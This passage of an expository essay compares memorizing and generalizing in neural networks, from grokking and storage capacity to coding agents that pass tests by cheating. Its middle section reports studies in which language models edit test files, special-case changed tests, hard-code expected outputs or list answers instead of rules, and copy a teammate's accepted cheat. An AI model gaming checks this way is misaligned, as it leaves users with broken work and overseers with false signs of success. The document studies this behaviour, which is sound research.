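3. A mechanism that produces high scores with small weights is "efficient". Over time, training strengthens efficient mechanisms at the expense of inefficient ones.
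4. The memorizing mechanism is less efficient than the general one but quicker to learn, so it dominates at first.

They call these mechanisms circuits, but they are parts of a network, unrelated to the logic circuits that Shannon counted.

The general mechanism already answers any question added to the training data, so it needs no extra weight as the dataset grows. The memorizing mechanism has to store each new answer, which takes more weight. Above some critical dataset size, the general mechanism should therefore be more efficient. The same crossover occurs in program search, where efficiency is measured in bits instead of weight.

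Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels to measure how large the weights must be for memorizing. For the general mechanism, they used networks trained on large datasets and checked that at least 95% of the size of their scores came from the rotations. With more data, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, but the general networks didn't. The results varied a lot between runs, and some memorizing networks reached the same scores with smaller weights than the general ones.

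The theory also predicts that the switch can reverse. If a network has grokked modular addition and training continues on only a small part of the data, below the critical size, memorizing is again more efficient, so the network should lose its general ability. In the experiments, accuracy on held-out questions fell sharply from 100% to nearly zero when the remaining dataset was small enough. As predicted, this drop came at the same dataset size for different strengths of weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking". Removing examples was enough to cause it, without any wrong answers or a new task.

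Near the critical size, the two mechanisms should be about equally strong. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with clearly partial generalization, one of them at 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully.

This range lies slightly above the estimated critical size. The answer key for 1,500 examples takes about 10,200 bits. If a program for modular addition takes 300 bits, a search for the shortest program would select it over a stored key once there are about 44 examples, ignoring the code that retrieves the answers. These networks switch from memorizing to generalizing only with far more examples, so their weights are a poor guide to program length, even though the weights needed to memorize and the length of a stored key grow with the data in the same way.

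Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because grokking also happens without it, only more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also tends toward efficient solutions. They expect less abrupt changes on realistic tasks, where networks combine many mechanisms that differ in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Modular addition, by contrast, has only two solutions, an efficient general one and an inefficient memorized one.

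### When memorizing is slower than generalizing

A search in order of length tries shorter programs first, however hard they would be to reach by small changes. Gradient descent has to reach a solution by small changes from its starting point, so the time needed to learn each solution matters too. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured this time for small transformers learning division in modular arithmetic. They trained each network on half of the possible questions and recorded how long it took to get 99% of the others right. To time memorization separately, they trained networks of the same size on random answers with the same total number of bits.

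Larger networks memorized much faster. The formula that Song and Ye fitted to their results gives about 3,100 passes to memorize a dataset that fills half of a network's storage capacity, and about 37 for one that fills a tenth. The answer key takes about 43,300 bits when the modulus is 113, so the networks in these two cases would have about 110,000 and 550,000 parameters.

The smallest networks that learned the task generalized immediately, without memorizing first. They had slightly too few parameters to store the whole key, according to Song and Ye's estimate. Somewhat larger networks did too, although they had room for the key. Grokking began at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than generalizing. Training therefore doesn't always produce a lookup table when the network has room for one.

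The formulas, which Song and Ye had fitted only to moduli up to 139, also predicted that above about 168 no size of network would grok in every run, because there would be too much data to memorize quickly. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. This agrees with the earlier finding that more data favors the general solution, but adds speed as a second reason.

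The time needed to find each solution also mattered in Schmidhuber's OOPS experiments, but there it favored patched programs over general ones.

### A measure of complexity for networks

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, offers another way to compare solutions, by how precisely the weights have to be set. Around a given solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within a small amount e of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to e^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. If e falls to a hundredth of its value, the volume falls to about a hundredth of its value when λ is 1, but to about a ten-thousandth when λ is 2.

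For a learner that weighs all settings by how well they fit n examples, the cost of a solution is approximately

n × (average loss) + λ × ln(n).

With 1,000 examples, a solution whose λ is higher by 10 therefore has a disadvantage of about 69 nats, or 100 bits. This resembles a penalty on program length, but it penalizes the precision the weights need instead of their size.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated λ while training networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 53, and averaged the results over 100 random starts. Training accuracy reached its maximum early. The estimated λ then rose to a peak and fell as accuracy on held-out questions improved, although the estimate used only the training data. This supports the idea that networks move from a more complex solution to a simpler one.

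Their formulas are less convincing. For a network of this size, they give a λ of at most about 27,000 for a memorizing solution and at most about 81,000 for a general solution that uses every neuron independently, although the general solution should have the lower one. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the formula for memorizing treats the first layer's weights as fixed. Cullen and colleagues also note that a general solution would have a lower λ if many neurons did the same work. But they found that wider networks ended with a higher λ even though all of them generalized.

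Other evidence is also mixed. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on modular addition, of which 168 grokked. Changes in the cost formula correlated with the time to grok in the predicted direction but explained little of the variation. In a separate trial on a wave-shaped function, a large memorizing network had a lower λ than a compact generalizing one.

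*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) describes grokking as a drop in description length, from an amount proportional to p² to one proportional to p, where p is the modulus. That would match the difference between a table of sums and a rule. However, this account relies on counting active components, which the paper describes as a possibly loose substitute for λ.

### Transformers that switch the other way

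Language models can pick up a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies when transformers do this by recognizing a task from training and when they use a method that also works for new tasks.

One experiment uses D urns, each with its own mix of eight kinds of ball. Every training sequence comes from one urn, and the transformer has to predict the next ball. The memorizing strategy works out which of the D urns the balls probably came from and uses that urn's mix. The general strategy allows for every possible mix. After ten balls, four of them red, it gives red a probability of (4 + 1) / (10 + 8), or about 28%. Two other experiments apply the same idea to fitting lines and classifying items.

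With few urns, the transformers memorized them, and with many, they used the general strategy. In between, they often started with the general strategy and switched to memorizing later, the reverse of grokking. Wurgaft and colleagues model the choice with the logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing:

γ × N^(1−α) × (loss advantage) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

N is the amount of training, and the loss advantage is how much better the memorizing strategy predicts sequences from the training urns than the general strategy does. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and general strategies. The researchers estimated them by compressing the code and data each strategy needs. K_M grows with the number of urns because the memorizing strategy has to store each urn's mix. The researchers fitted the constants α, β and γ to the transformer's predictions.

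Early in training, the second term dominates and favors the simpler, general strategy. The first term keeps growing, so if memorizing predicts even slightly better, it eventually replaces the general strategy. The time this takes depends on the ratio of the complexity term to the loss advantage. If α were one half, doubling that ratio would quadruple the time.

With only three fitted constants, the model closely matched the transformers' behavior. For fitting lines, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in their predictions. For classification, its predictions matched theirs 92% of the time, and for the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. In all three experiments, the probability the model assigned to memorizing had a correlation of at least 0.98 with how close the transformer's predictions were to those of the memorizing strategy.

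The direction of the switch depends on whether memorizing improves predictions on the training data. In modular addition, the memorized answers and the rule both fit the training data perfectly, so which one lasts depends on how efficient each solution is. In the urn experiment, knowing the training urns gives better predictions on training sequences, and this advantage adds up with every new sequence. Varma and colleagues mention an experiment by Singh and others in which memorized knowledge replaced in-context learning when the network was trained without weight decay, while in-context learning remained strong with weight decay.

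Wider networks also memorized more, which the model fit with a lower β, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity. The model is closer to program search than the grokking theory is, because its penalty depends on the length of compressed code. But β is fitted, and Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed link between program length and what is simple for a transformer is a weak point.

### How much a network can store

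Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how many bits a transformer can store. They trained transformers on sequences of 64 tokens (the units of text a language model reads), drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Because the tokens are random, the sequences have no pattern to learn, and each contains 704 bits, or 11 per token. The number of bits memorized from a sequence is 704 minus its length when compressed using the trained network's predictions. The researchers added this up over all sequences. As they increased the amount of data, the total rose and then leveled off at the network's capacity.

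Capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or roughly 35,700 sequences. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored no additional answers. These figures are lower limits on capacity because gradient descent may not find the best way to store data.

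Other experiments give lower numbers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2 bits per parameter on one model for adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an existing model.

| What the network memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
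| Random sequences, 16-bit weights (Morris and colleagues) | 3.51 |
| Random sequences, 32-bit weights (Morris and colleagues) | 3.83 |
| Synthetic facts (Allen-Zhu and Li) | About 2 |
| Random sequences in an adapter (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*) | At least 2.00 |
| Random answers in modular arithmetic (Song and Ye) | 0.785 |

If a network stores 3.6 bits per parameter, the answer keys of GPQA Diamond, MMLU and MMLU-Pro would together fit into about 20,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's total. This estimate excludes whatever the network needs to recognize the questions.

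Morris and colleagues then trained transformers on real text, which networks can both memorize and generalize from. Predictions on new text began to improve only when the training data exceeded the network's capacity, at around 100,000 short sequences. One explanation is that a full network has to store what its examples have in common instead of each example separately. With enough data, the networks completed training sequences no more often than unseen ones, so nearly all of their successes came from general knowledge.

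Networks can generalize without filling their memory, as small transformers trained on modular division did in Song and Ye's experiments. This may be because modular division has a single compact rule, which gradient descent can find quickly. Text has many regularities, and learning them all takes far more data.

### Double descent and the speed prior

As a network gets larger, its errors on new examples often fall, then rise, and then fall again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described this pattern, called double descent, in 2019. The errors peak when the network is just about large enough to fit all its training data. Morris and colleagues varied the amount of data instead and found the same peak where that amount matched the network's capacity.

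In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger uses double descent as evidence against speed priors. A larger network needs more computation, so the fastest network that fits the data is also the smallest. That puts it at the peak of the double descent curve, where generalization is worst. If this is right, selecting for speed produces bad results on real data as well as in thought experiments with lookup tables.

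A commenter replied that double descent experiments vary the width of the network (the number of neurons in each layer), and that networks with the same number of layers run at about the same speed. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of multiplications between layers, but a computer can do these in parallel, so the reply is right if speed means the number of steps that must happen one after another. Hubinger's argument still applies to total computation, which is closer to circuit size. He accepts that it doesn't apply to depth, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well.

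The argument would also count against preferring short programs if the number of parameters measured a program's length. But choosing the smallest network that training can fit to the data is a poor proxy for choosing the shortest or fastest program, because gradient descent finds only some of the functions a network can compute. And in modular division, the smallest networks that fit the training data generalized immediately. The peak is therefore weak evidence about what an exhaustive search for fast programs would return.

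### Penalizing description length directly

Researchers can also add a program's length to the training objective. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) minimized the bits needed to describe a network plus the bits needed to encode the training data using its predictions. The description covers the network's neurons, connections and weights, with the weights written as fractions. A weight of 0.1 takes few bits because it equals 1/10, while the smaller weight 0.02234 takes more because it equals 1,117/50,000.

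Ordinary penalties depend on the size of the weights. The L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, and L2, which corresponds to weight decay, adds up their squares. In principle, a network could store a whole dataset in the digits of one tiny weight without making either penalty large.

The tasks were small artificial languages, such as strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. The researchers used a genetic search, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. They included a correct network in the starting population to see whether each penalty would preserve it. For the first language, the new strings had up to 1,000 more a's than the longest one in training. The table shows the length of the final network and how far its loss on new strings exceeded the best possible loss.

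| Penalty | Equal numbers of a's and b's | Matched parentheses and brackets | Toy English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct network at the start | 139 bits | 579 bits | 870 bits |
| Description length | 139 bits, 0.1% | 327 bits, 2.0% | 414 bits, 2.0% |
| L1 | 460 bits, 0.2% | 1,629 bits, 16.1% | 1,215 bits, 12.6% |
| L2 | 600 bits, 11.4% | 2,248 bits, 21.3% | 1,330 bits, 21.0% |
| Size limit only | 430 bits, 13.0% | 1,757 bits, 12.5% | 2,625 bits, 39.4% |

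In the first language, the search with only a size limit fit accidental features of the training data, which shortened the encoding of that data by about 44 bits. This made the network's description 291 bits longer, so a search using the penalty on description length would have rejected the change.

The same penalty also replaced two of the correct networks with shorter, slightly wrong ones. For parentheses and brackets, the new network was 252 bits shorter and needed only about nine more bits to encode the training data. For toy English, the shorter network gave zero probability to some correct continuations. With limited data, an approximation can therefore have a lower combined length for network and data than the exact solution, although Abudy and colleagues present their method as selecting perfect solutions over approximations. When the search could change only the weights, the penalty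 preserved the exact solution for brackets, while L1 and L2 still made it worse.

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024), an earlier study of another type of network, found that the correct solution for one language was an optimum under description length but not under L1 or L2 regularization. These results show that weight decay doesn't favor the general solution for every rule, although it does for modular addition when the dataset is large.

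Abudy and colleagues also used gradient descent on three of the tasks, starting from the correct weights. For matched parentheses, the excess loss on new strings rose from 0.8% to 5.0% with an L1 penalty and to 4.4% with an L2 penalty. Each penalty was tried at only one strength. Without a penalty, the excess loss rose only to 1.0%, but the approximate length of the weights grew from 148 to 4,876 bits because small adjustments turned simple fractions into long ones.

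The researchers couldn't use gradient descent with the description-length penalty, because the length of a fraction jumps when its value changes slightly. Going from 0.1 to 0.1001, for instance, replaces 1/10 with 1,001/10,000. Gradient descent needs a penalty that changes smoothly, so for now this one requires slower methods such as genetic search, which they have tried only on small networks.

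## Language models that write programs to pass tests

In the modern form of program search, a language model proposes programs and a computer runs each one on a fixed set of tests. A selection procedure may then keep the program with the best score, or reinforcement learning may adjust the model so that it writes more programs like the ones that passed. A genetic search changes candidates at random and Levin search tries programs in a fixed order, but a language model has learned from a huge amount of human code, so even its first proposal often works.

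Either method can select cheats often even when the model rarely writes them. Suppose each program the model writes has probability h of being a general program that passes and probability c of being a cheat that passes. If the search keeps the first program that passes, that program is a cheat with probability c / (c + h). If h is 50% and c is 1%, this is about 2%. On a harder task where h is only 0.1%, it is about 91%, even though c is still 1%.

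### Patches that pass the tests

Automated program repair had this problem before language models. A repair system generates changes to a faulty program, called patches, until the program passes its tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) retells a story about GenProg, a repair system that evolves its patches. GenProg had to produce a program that sorts a list, and its solution returned an empty list. This passed because the test only checked whether the output was in order, and an empty list counts as sorted.

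Software engineers call a patch "overfitting" if it passes every available test but is still wrong. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces the term to Smith and colleagues and reports that the problem persists with language models. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, overfitting patches inflate reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points on average. Of the faulty language-model patches classified in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes* (2026), 16.38% were overfitting.

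Letting a model revise its patch against visible tests doesn't reliably help. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), 14 of 22 patches revised this way failed the hidden tests. Overfitting remained common even when the model learned only whether its patch had passed.

### Impossible coding tasks

It is often hard to tell whether a program that passes its tests is a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by making the tests contradict the written task. In one example, a function has to count certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The right count is 2, but the changed test expects 3. The instructions tell the model to follow the written task, so any program that passes must be a cheat.

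GPT-5, released in August 2025, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the programming contest problems with one changed answer. On the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer, OpenAI's models mostly wrote a special case for the changed test, while Claude models mostly edited the test files.

Several changes to the set-up lowered these rates:

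| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, contest problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Option to stop and report a faulty task, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and report a faulty task, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several, SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

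The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them, but not from writing code that treated the test inputs as special cases.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran similar experiments on newer models. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed. It reported the faulty test in all 84 of those cases.

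### Tasks with an honest solution

Models cheat less often when a correct program can pass the tests. Gabor and colleagues gave three coding agents 154 hard contest problems and most of the tests for them. On the 145 well-specified problems, OpenAI's Codex (using GPT-5) hard-coded answers in 0.7% of its solutions, Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4) in 2.1%, and Gemini CLI (using Gemini 2.5 Pro) in none.

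Gabor and colleagues classed a further 20.7% of Claude Code's solutions as heuristic. Such a program might compute the answer for small inputs but always return 0 for large ones. Three of these programs passed all the tests, including some that the agent had never seen. In later runs with newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reward hacking declined among Anthropic's reasoning models, but there was no clear trend overall.

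Models often hard-code answers only as a last resort. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual check of 700 solutions to contest problems, all written by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Of these, 56 contained memorized sample answers, and another four guessed a constant or something similar. All but one of these 60 failed every hidden test. In total, 566 solutions passed, and about 44% of the 134 that failed contained such a cheat.

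Cheating is much more common on some data-analysis tasks. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to write programs that predict a value for each row of a table. In one task, each row belongs to a source, such as a user or a device, and the same sources appear in both the training data and the test. A program can therefore average a source's earlier values, which works on the test but fails for new sources. Across three tasks, 57.1% of runs ended in a cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%, partly because Kimi K2.5 logged no experiments in many of its runs.

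### Lists instead of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) describe several trains to a model, tell it which ones go east, and ask for a rule that explains why. The right rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car, but a model can instead list the eastbound trains by name. A checker that only compares the predicted directions with the correct ones accepts both answers.

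To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues check each answer again after renaming every train and car. For example, train0 becomes t1, but its red car stays red. The rule about red cars still works, whereas a list that includes train0 fails because no train has that name any more. Renaming also exposes lists that look like rules, such as "a train goes east if it has any of these eleven named cars".

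The table shows results for the 250 hardest tasks. The last column counts answers that passed only with the original names.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Passed only with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
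| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 |

Helff and colleagues found such answers only in models trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, though they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo 3 had this training and didn't produce such answers, but OLMo 3.1, which had more of it, did.

A controlled experiment supports the link. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, one with the simple checker and one with the checker that renames the trains. After about 250 of 500 training steps, the first copy's score kept rising on the simple checker but leveled off on the one that renames the trains. The gap between its two scores reached about 3.5 points out of 10, while the second copy showed almost no gap.

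Renaming exposes programs that list the answers, but not programs that use a wrong rule. If the correct rule is that eastbound trains have a red car, but every eastbound train in the task also has a short car and no westbound train does, a rule about short cars passes both checks. Like the eight-bit counter, it would fail only on new cases where the two rules give different answers.

### Printing a sequence or computing it

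*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) makes a similar distinction for number sequences. It asks models for formulas or programs that reproduce a sequence and sorts the correct answers into three types. A "print" answer just repeats the sequence. An "ordinal" answer lists the positions of the ones in a sequence of zeros and ones. Any other correct answer counts as a real attempt to compute the sequence.

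The score multiplies the share of each type by how well the answers compress the sequences. It then divides the result by 10 for ordinal answers and by 100 for prints. These are some of the results for 100 short binary sequences:

| Model | Released | Computed | Ordinal | Print | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
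| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2024 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 | Late 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The published results include no models from 2026. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues take the zeros as evidence that newer models have become worse at abstraction. But GPT-5.2 could surely have copied out a short sequence, so it was presumably trying to find a formula and getting it wrong, which is a failure but not memorization.

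The scoring also counts printing the sequence as a failure even when the sequence has no pattern and no program could do much better. Only theoretical ideals and the researchers' own method receive a perfect score of 1.000, and that method also supplies the measure of compression. Part of the method relies on the recorded outputs of a huge number of tiny programs, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues concede that some methods of this kind resemble a giant lookup table.

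Models did better on sequences of whole numbers, probably because their training data included many of these sequences along with their formulas. A memorized formula can still be a general program. For example, a formula that produces the prime numbers continues correctly past the end of the test, whether or not the model memorized it.

When ChatGPT had to write programs that generate whole-number sequences, most of its correct programs just printed the sequence. In most programming languages, its programs also compressed the sequences less as the sequences became more complex. A search for short programs would show the same tendency.

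### When the cheat is shorter

A preference for simple programs can explain a cheat only if the cheat is shorter than the honest solution. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 large programs, including a C compiler. One agent wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the 46 visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs. The search procedure chose this lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

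The table takes about 63 lines per visible test. At that rate, it would need about 125 tests to be as long as the 7,900-line compiler. It would need about 790 to match the benchmark's reference compiler, which passes every test and has about 50,000 lines. This task has 46 tests, so the table is much shorter than either compiler.

Yet the search procedure ignored length and chose the table because the table passed more visible tests. If length had decided the choice, tables would probably have won most of the other tasks too, since those tasks average only 59 visible tests but 19,500 lines of reference code. But Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. For example, one database could join two tables and group rows, but couldn't group by a column from a joined table.

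Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. A preference for short programs would produce this pattern, since the longest tasks have nearly nine times as much reference code as the shortest but about the same number of visible tests. The pattern could also arise because longer programs are harder to write.

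In the train tasks, the cheat of naming the eastbound trains is often longer than the rule. In the notation that Helff and colleagues use, naming one eastbound train takes 18 characters and the rule about red cars takes 44 without spaces, so the rule is shorter when there are three or more eastbound trains. GPT-5 mini answered one task by naming ten trains, which takes 180 characters. The rule for that task may have been more complicated than the one about red cars, but it would have had to be about four times as long to match the list.

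Hard-coding can also make a working program longer. In the *X-Coder* sample, the only passing solution with hard-coded answers also contained a correct general algorithm. The stored answers were unnecessary, so a search for the shortest program would have removed them.

On some tasks, a program can cheat without storing the answers. In the task with repeated sources, the training data already contain the values to look up, so the cheating program stays the same length however many rows there are. More data therefore wouldn't make the honest program shorter than the cheating one. Cheating across all three tasks fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, but it didn't fall in this task. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data usually make the honest pattern easier to learn, but that agents still take the shortcut when it remains the easiest way to get a high score.

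### When the cheat is easier to find

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the honest solution is short but takes some searching. For instance, given the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, a model should write 3 × 5 + 7, but it can cheat by changing the problem or the code that checks the answer. Two of eight models learned to cheat when trained on this task with reinforcement learning.

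They next trained models on 15,599 example solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. All of these solutions had passed the tests, but about 1.2% were cheats. Most of the larger models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. Removing the cheats from the examples kept that model's cheating near zero. The honest solutions were just as short as before, so cheating stayed rare because the model came up with cheats less readily.

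The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Among one model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share with hard-coded answers or similar cheats rose from 4% to 41%. Penalizing cheats during training lowered this share from 38% to 15% for another model.

More searching can also lead to more cheating. On the hardest train tasks, raising GPT-5 mini's effort from low to high increased the share it solved with a real rule from 8% to 44%. It also increased the number of answers that were just lists, which passed only with the original names, from none to 59 of 250.

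Vaid's experiments changed the information given to a model while keeping the problems and their possible solutions the same. Showing GPT-5.6 Luna a working cheat, without saying who wrote it, raised cheating from 4 of 60 cases to 12. Telling it that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, without showing it an example, raised cheating more, from 4 of 68 cases to 30. In another experiment that also included this statement, a single accepted cheat by a teammate raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

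A language model can itself serve as the reference computer, with an output of probability p counting as log2(1/p) bits long. By this measure, Vaid's sentence about acceptance shortened the cheat from about 4.1 bits to 1.2, and an accepted example shortened it to less than 0.1, although the code itself got no shorter. A program that is shorter in this sense is one the model is more likely to write, and so easier to find, but its length depends on the instructions and examples as well as on the code.

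### When the task is impossible or badly specified

If no honest program can pass a task's tests, only programs that cheat can pass, however long they are. This is true of every task in *ImpossibleBench*, and contest problems can have the same flaw by accident. In Gabor and colleagues' set, nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's rules. Each of the three agents hard-coded answers to between two and four of these, compared with at most 2.1% of the well-specified problems. Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the difference is large.

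Agents don't always cheat when a task is impossible. In one of Prasad and colleagues' tasks, the program has to predict coin tosses, so no honest program can do better than chance. The agents could read the answers in the test file but were instructed not to use them directly. Only 16.3% of these runs ended in a cheat, compared with 82.5% in the task with repeated sources.

Unclear instructions don't explain most of the cheating in these data tasks either. In half the runs, the models were told only to get a high score. In the other half, they were also told not to use shortcuts that wouldn't work on new data, which lowered the average cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8% for GPT-5.4 and rose from 51.1% to 59.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though that increase may be due to chance.

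A test can also leave out part of the task. Zhao and colleagues examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed all of the more than 900 tests in a standard compiler test suite, and it is far too capable to be a lookup table. But it accepted many faulty programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that gives text where a number belongs, because the suite only checked whether correct programs ran correctly.

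## Tests that a lookup table cannot pass

Including some faulty programs in the compiler suite would have exposed this gap, but a lookup table could store the right responses to those too. Philosophers have long argued about whether any test of behavior can rule out stored answers.

### A tree of stored replies

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that could pass an hour-long version by looking up every reply. Its programmers list every remark the judge could open with and write a sensible reply to each. They then do the same for everything the judge could say next, and so on until the stored conversations are an hour long. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. During the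 test, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints the next reply.

Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. If he is right, a machine that can reply sensibly to anything may still lack intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how the machine produces its replies.

The tree would be enormous. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. At 100 sentences an hour, that gives 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations.

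Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, counts the entries a lookup table would need for a much simpler task. A person who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and looks up the sum in a book. The first number gives the chapter, the second the section, and so on through twenty levels. Each number has 10^10 possible values, so the book needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to hold 10^100 entries. A book with 10^20 entries, which Levesque considered the limit of what anyone could build, would have a 10^-180 chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

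A pamphlet would be enough, though, if it contained a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for carrying and working through the columns. Levesque argues that anyone who memorized the pamphlet would know how to add.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing test as interactive proof*, uses the size of the table to defend Turing's test. His argument, with its supporting steps, is roughly this:

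1. A machine does well in many separate conversations, each at least a minute long.
2. It is then almost certain that the machine can reply sensibly to a large share of everything anyone could say in a minute.
3. No physically possible machine could store replies to that many remarks.
4. A machine that can reply sensibly to whatever people say, without having memorized the replies, is intelligent.

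The second step relies on random sampling. A machine that can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations has less than about a 1 in 500 chance of handling at least 75 out of 100 random ones. For at least 750 out of 1,000, the chance is below 1 in 10^27.

For the third step, Shieber generously assumes that a region of space 10^-35 meters across can hold one bit. The universe then has room for fewer than 10^200 bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are more than 10^200 possible remarks of 670 characters, which take about 40 seconds to say. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, there would be more possible four-minute remarks than bits.

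*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) takes the speed of light into account. A stored reply is useless if it is too far away to arrive before the test ends, which lowers the limit on the length of conversation a machine could cover from about 37 seconds to 27. A machine with a one-mile radius that stored a terabit per cubic centimeter could cover only 5.6 seconds.

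Block had already answered the objection about size. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. Shieber accepts this and claims only that passing the test is overwhelming statistical evidence of intelligence. Levesque considers "possible in principle" an empty phrase when the book can't exist. Both sides can be right, since Block's machine can refute a definition without giving anyone a reason to suspect that a real machine is a lookup table.

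A search through all programs on an imaginary, unlimited computer could include Block's tree, because the size of the universe wouldn't limit the size of a program. But if the test covered every possible conversation, a search for short programs would find one that can hold a conversation long before it reached the tree. A fixed test covers only a few conversations, so a table needs to store answers only for those. In Levesque's example, each sum takes at most 38 bits, so the answers to 1,000 known lists fit in less than five kilobytes.

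### Requiring compression

In the late 1990s, David Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek proposed that Turing's test also require the machine to have a compressed representation of the subject. Compressing data requires finding regularities in them, which Dowe and Hájek considered central to learning. Block's tree would fail because it is not compressed. Pruss (2024) suggests a simpler rule that limits the machine's memory to within a factor of ten of a human's.

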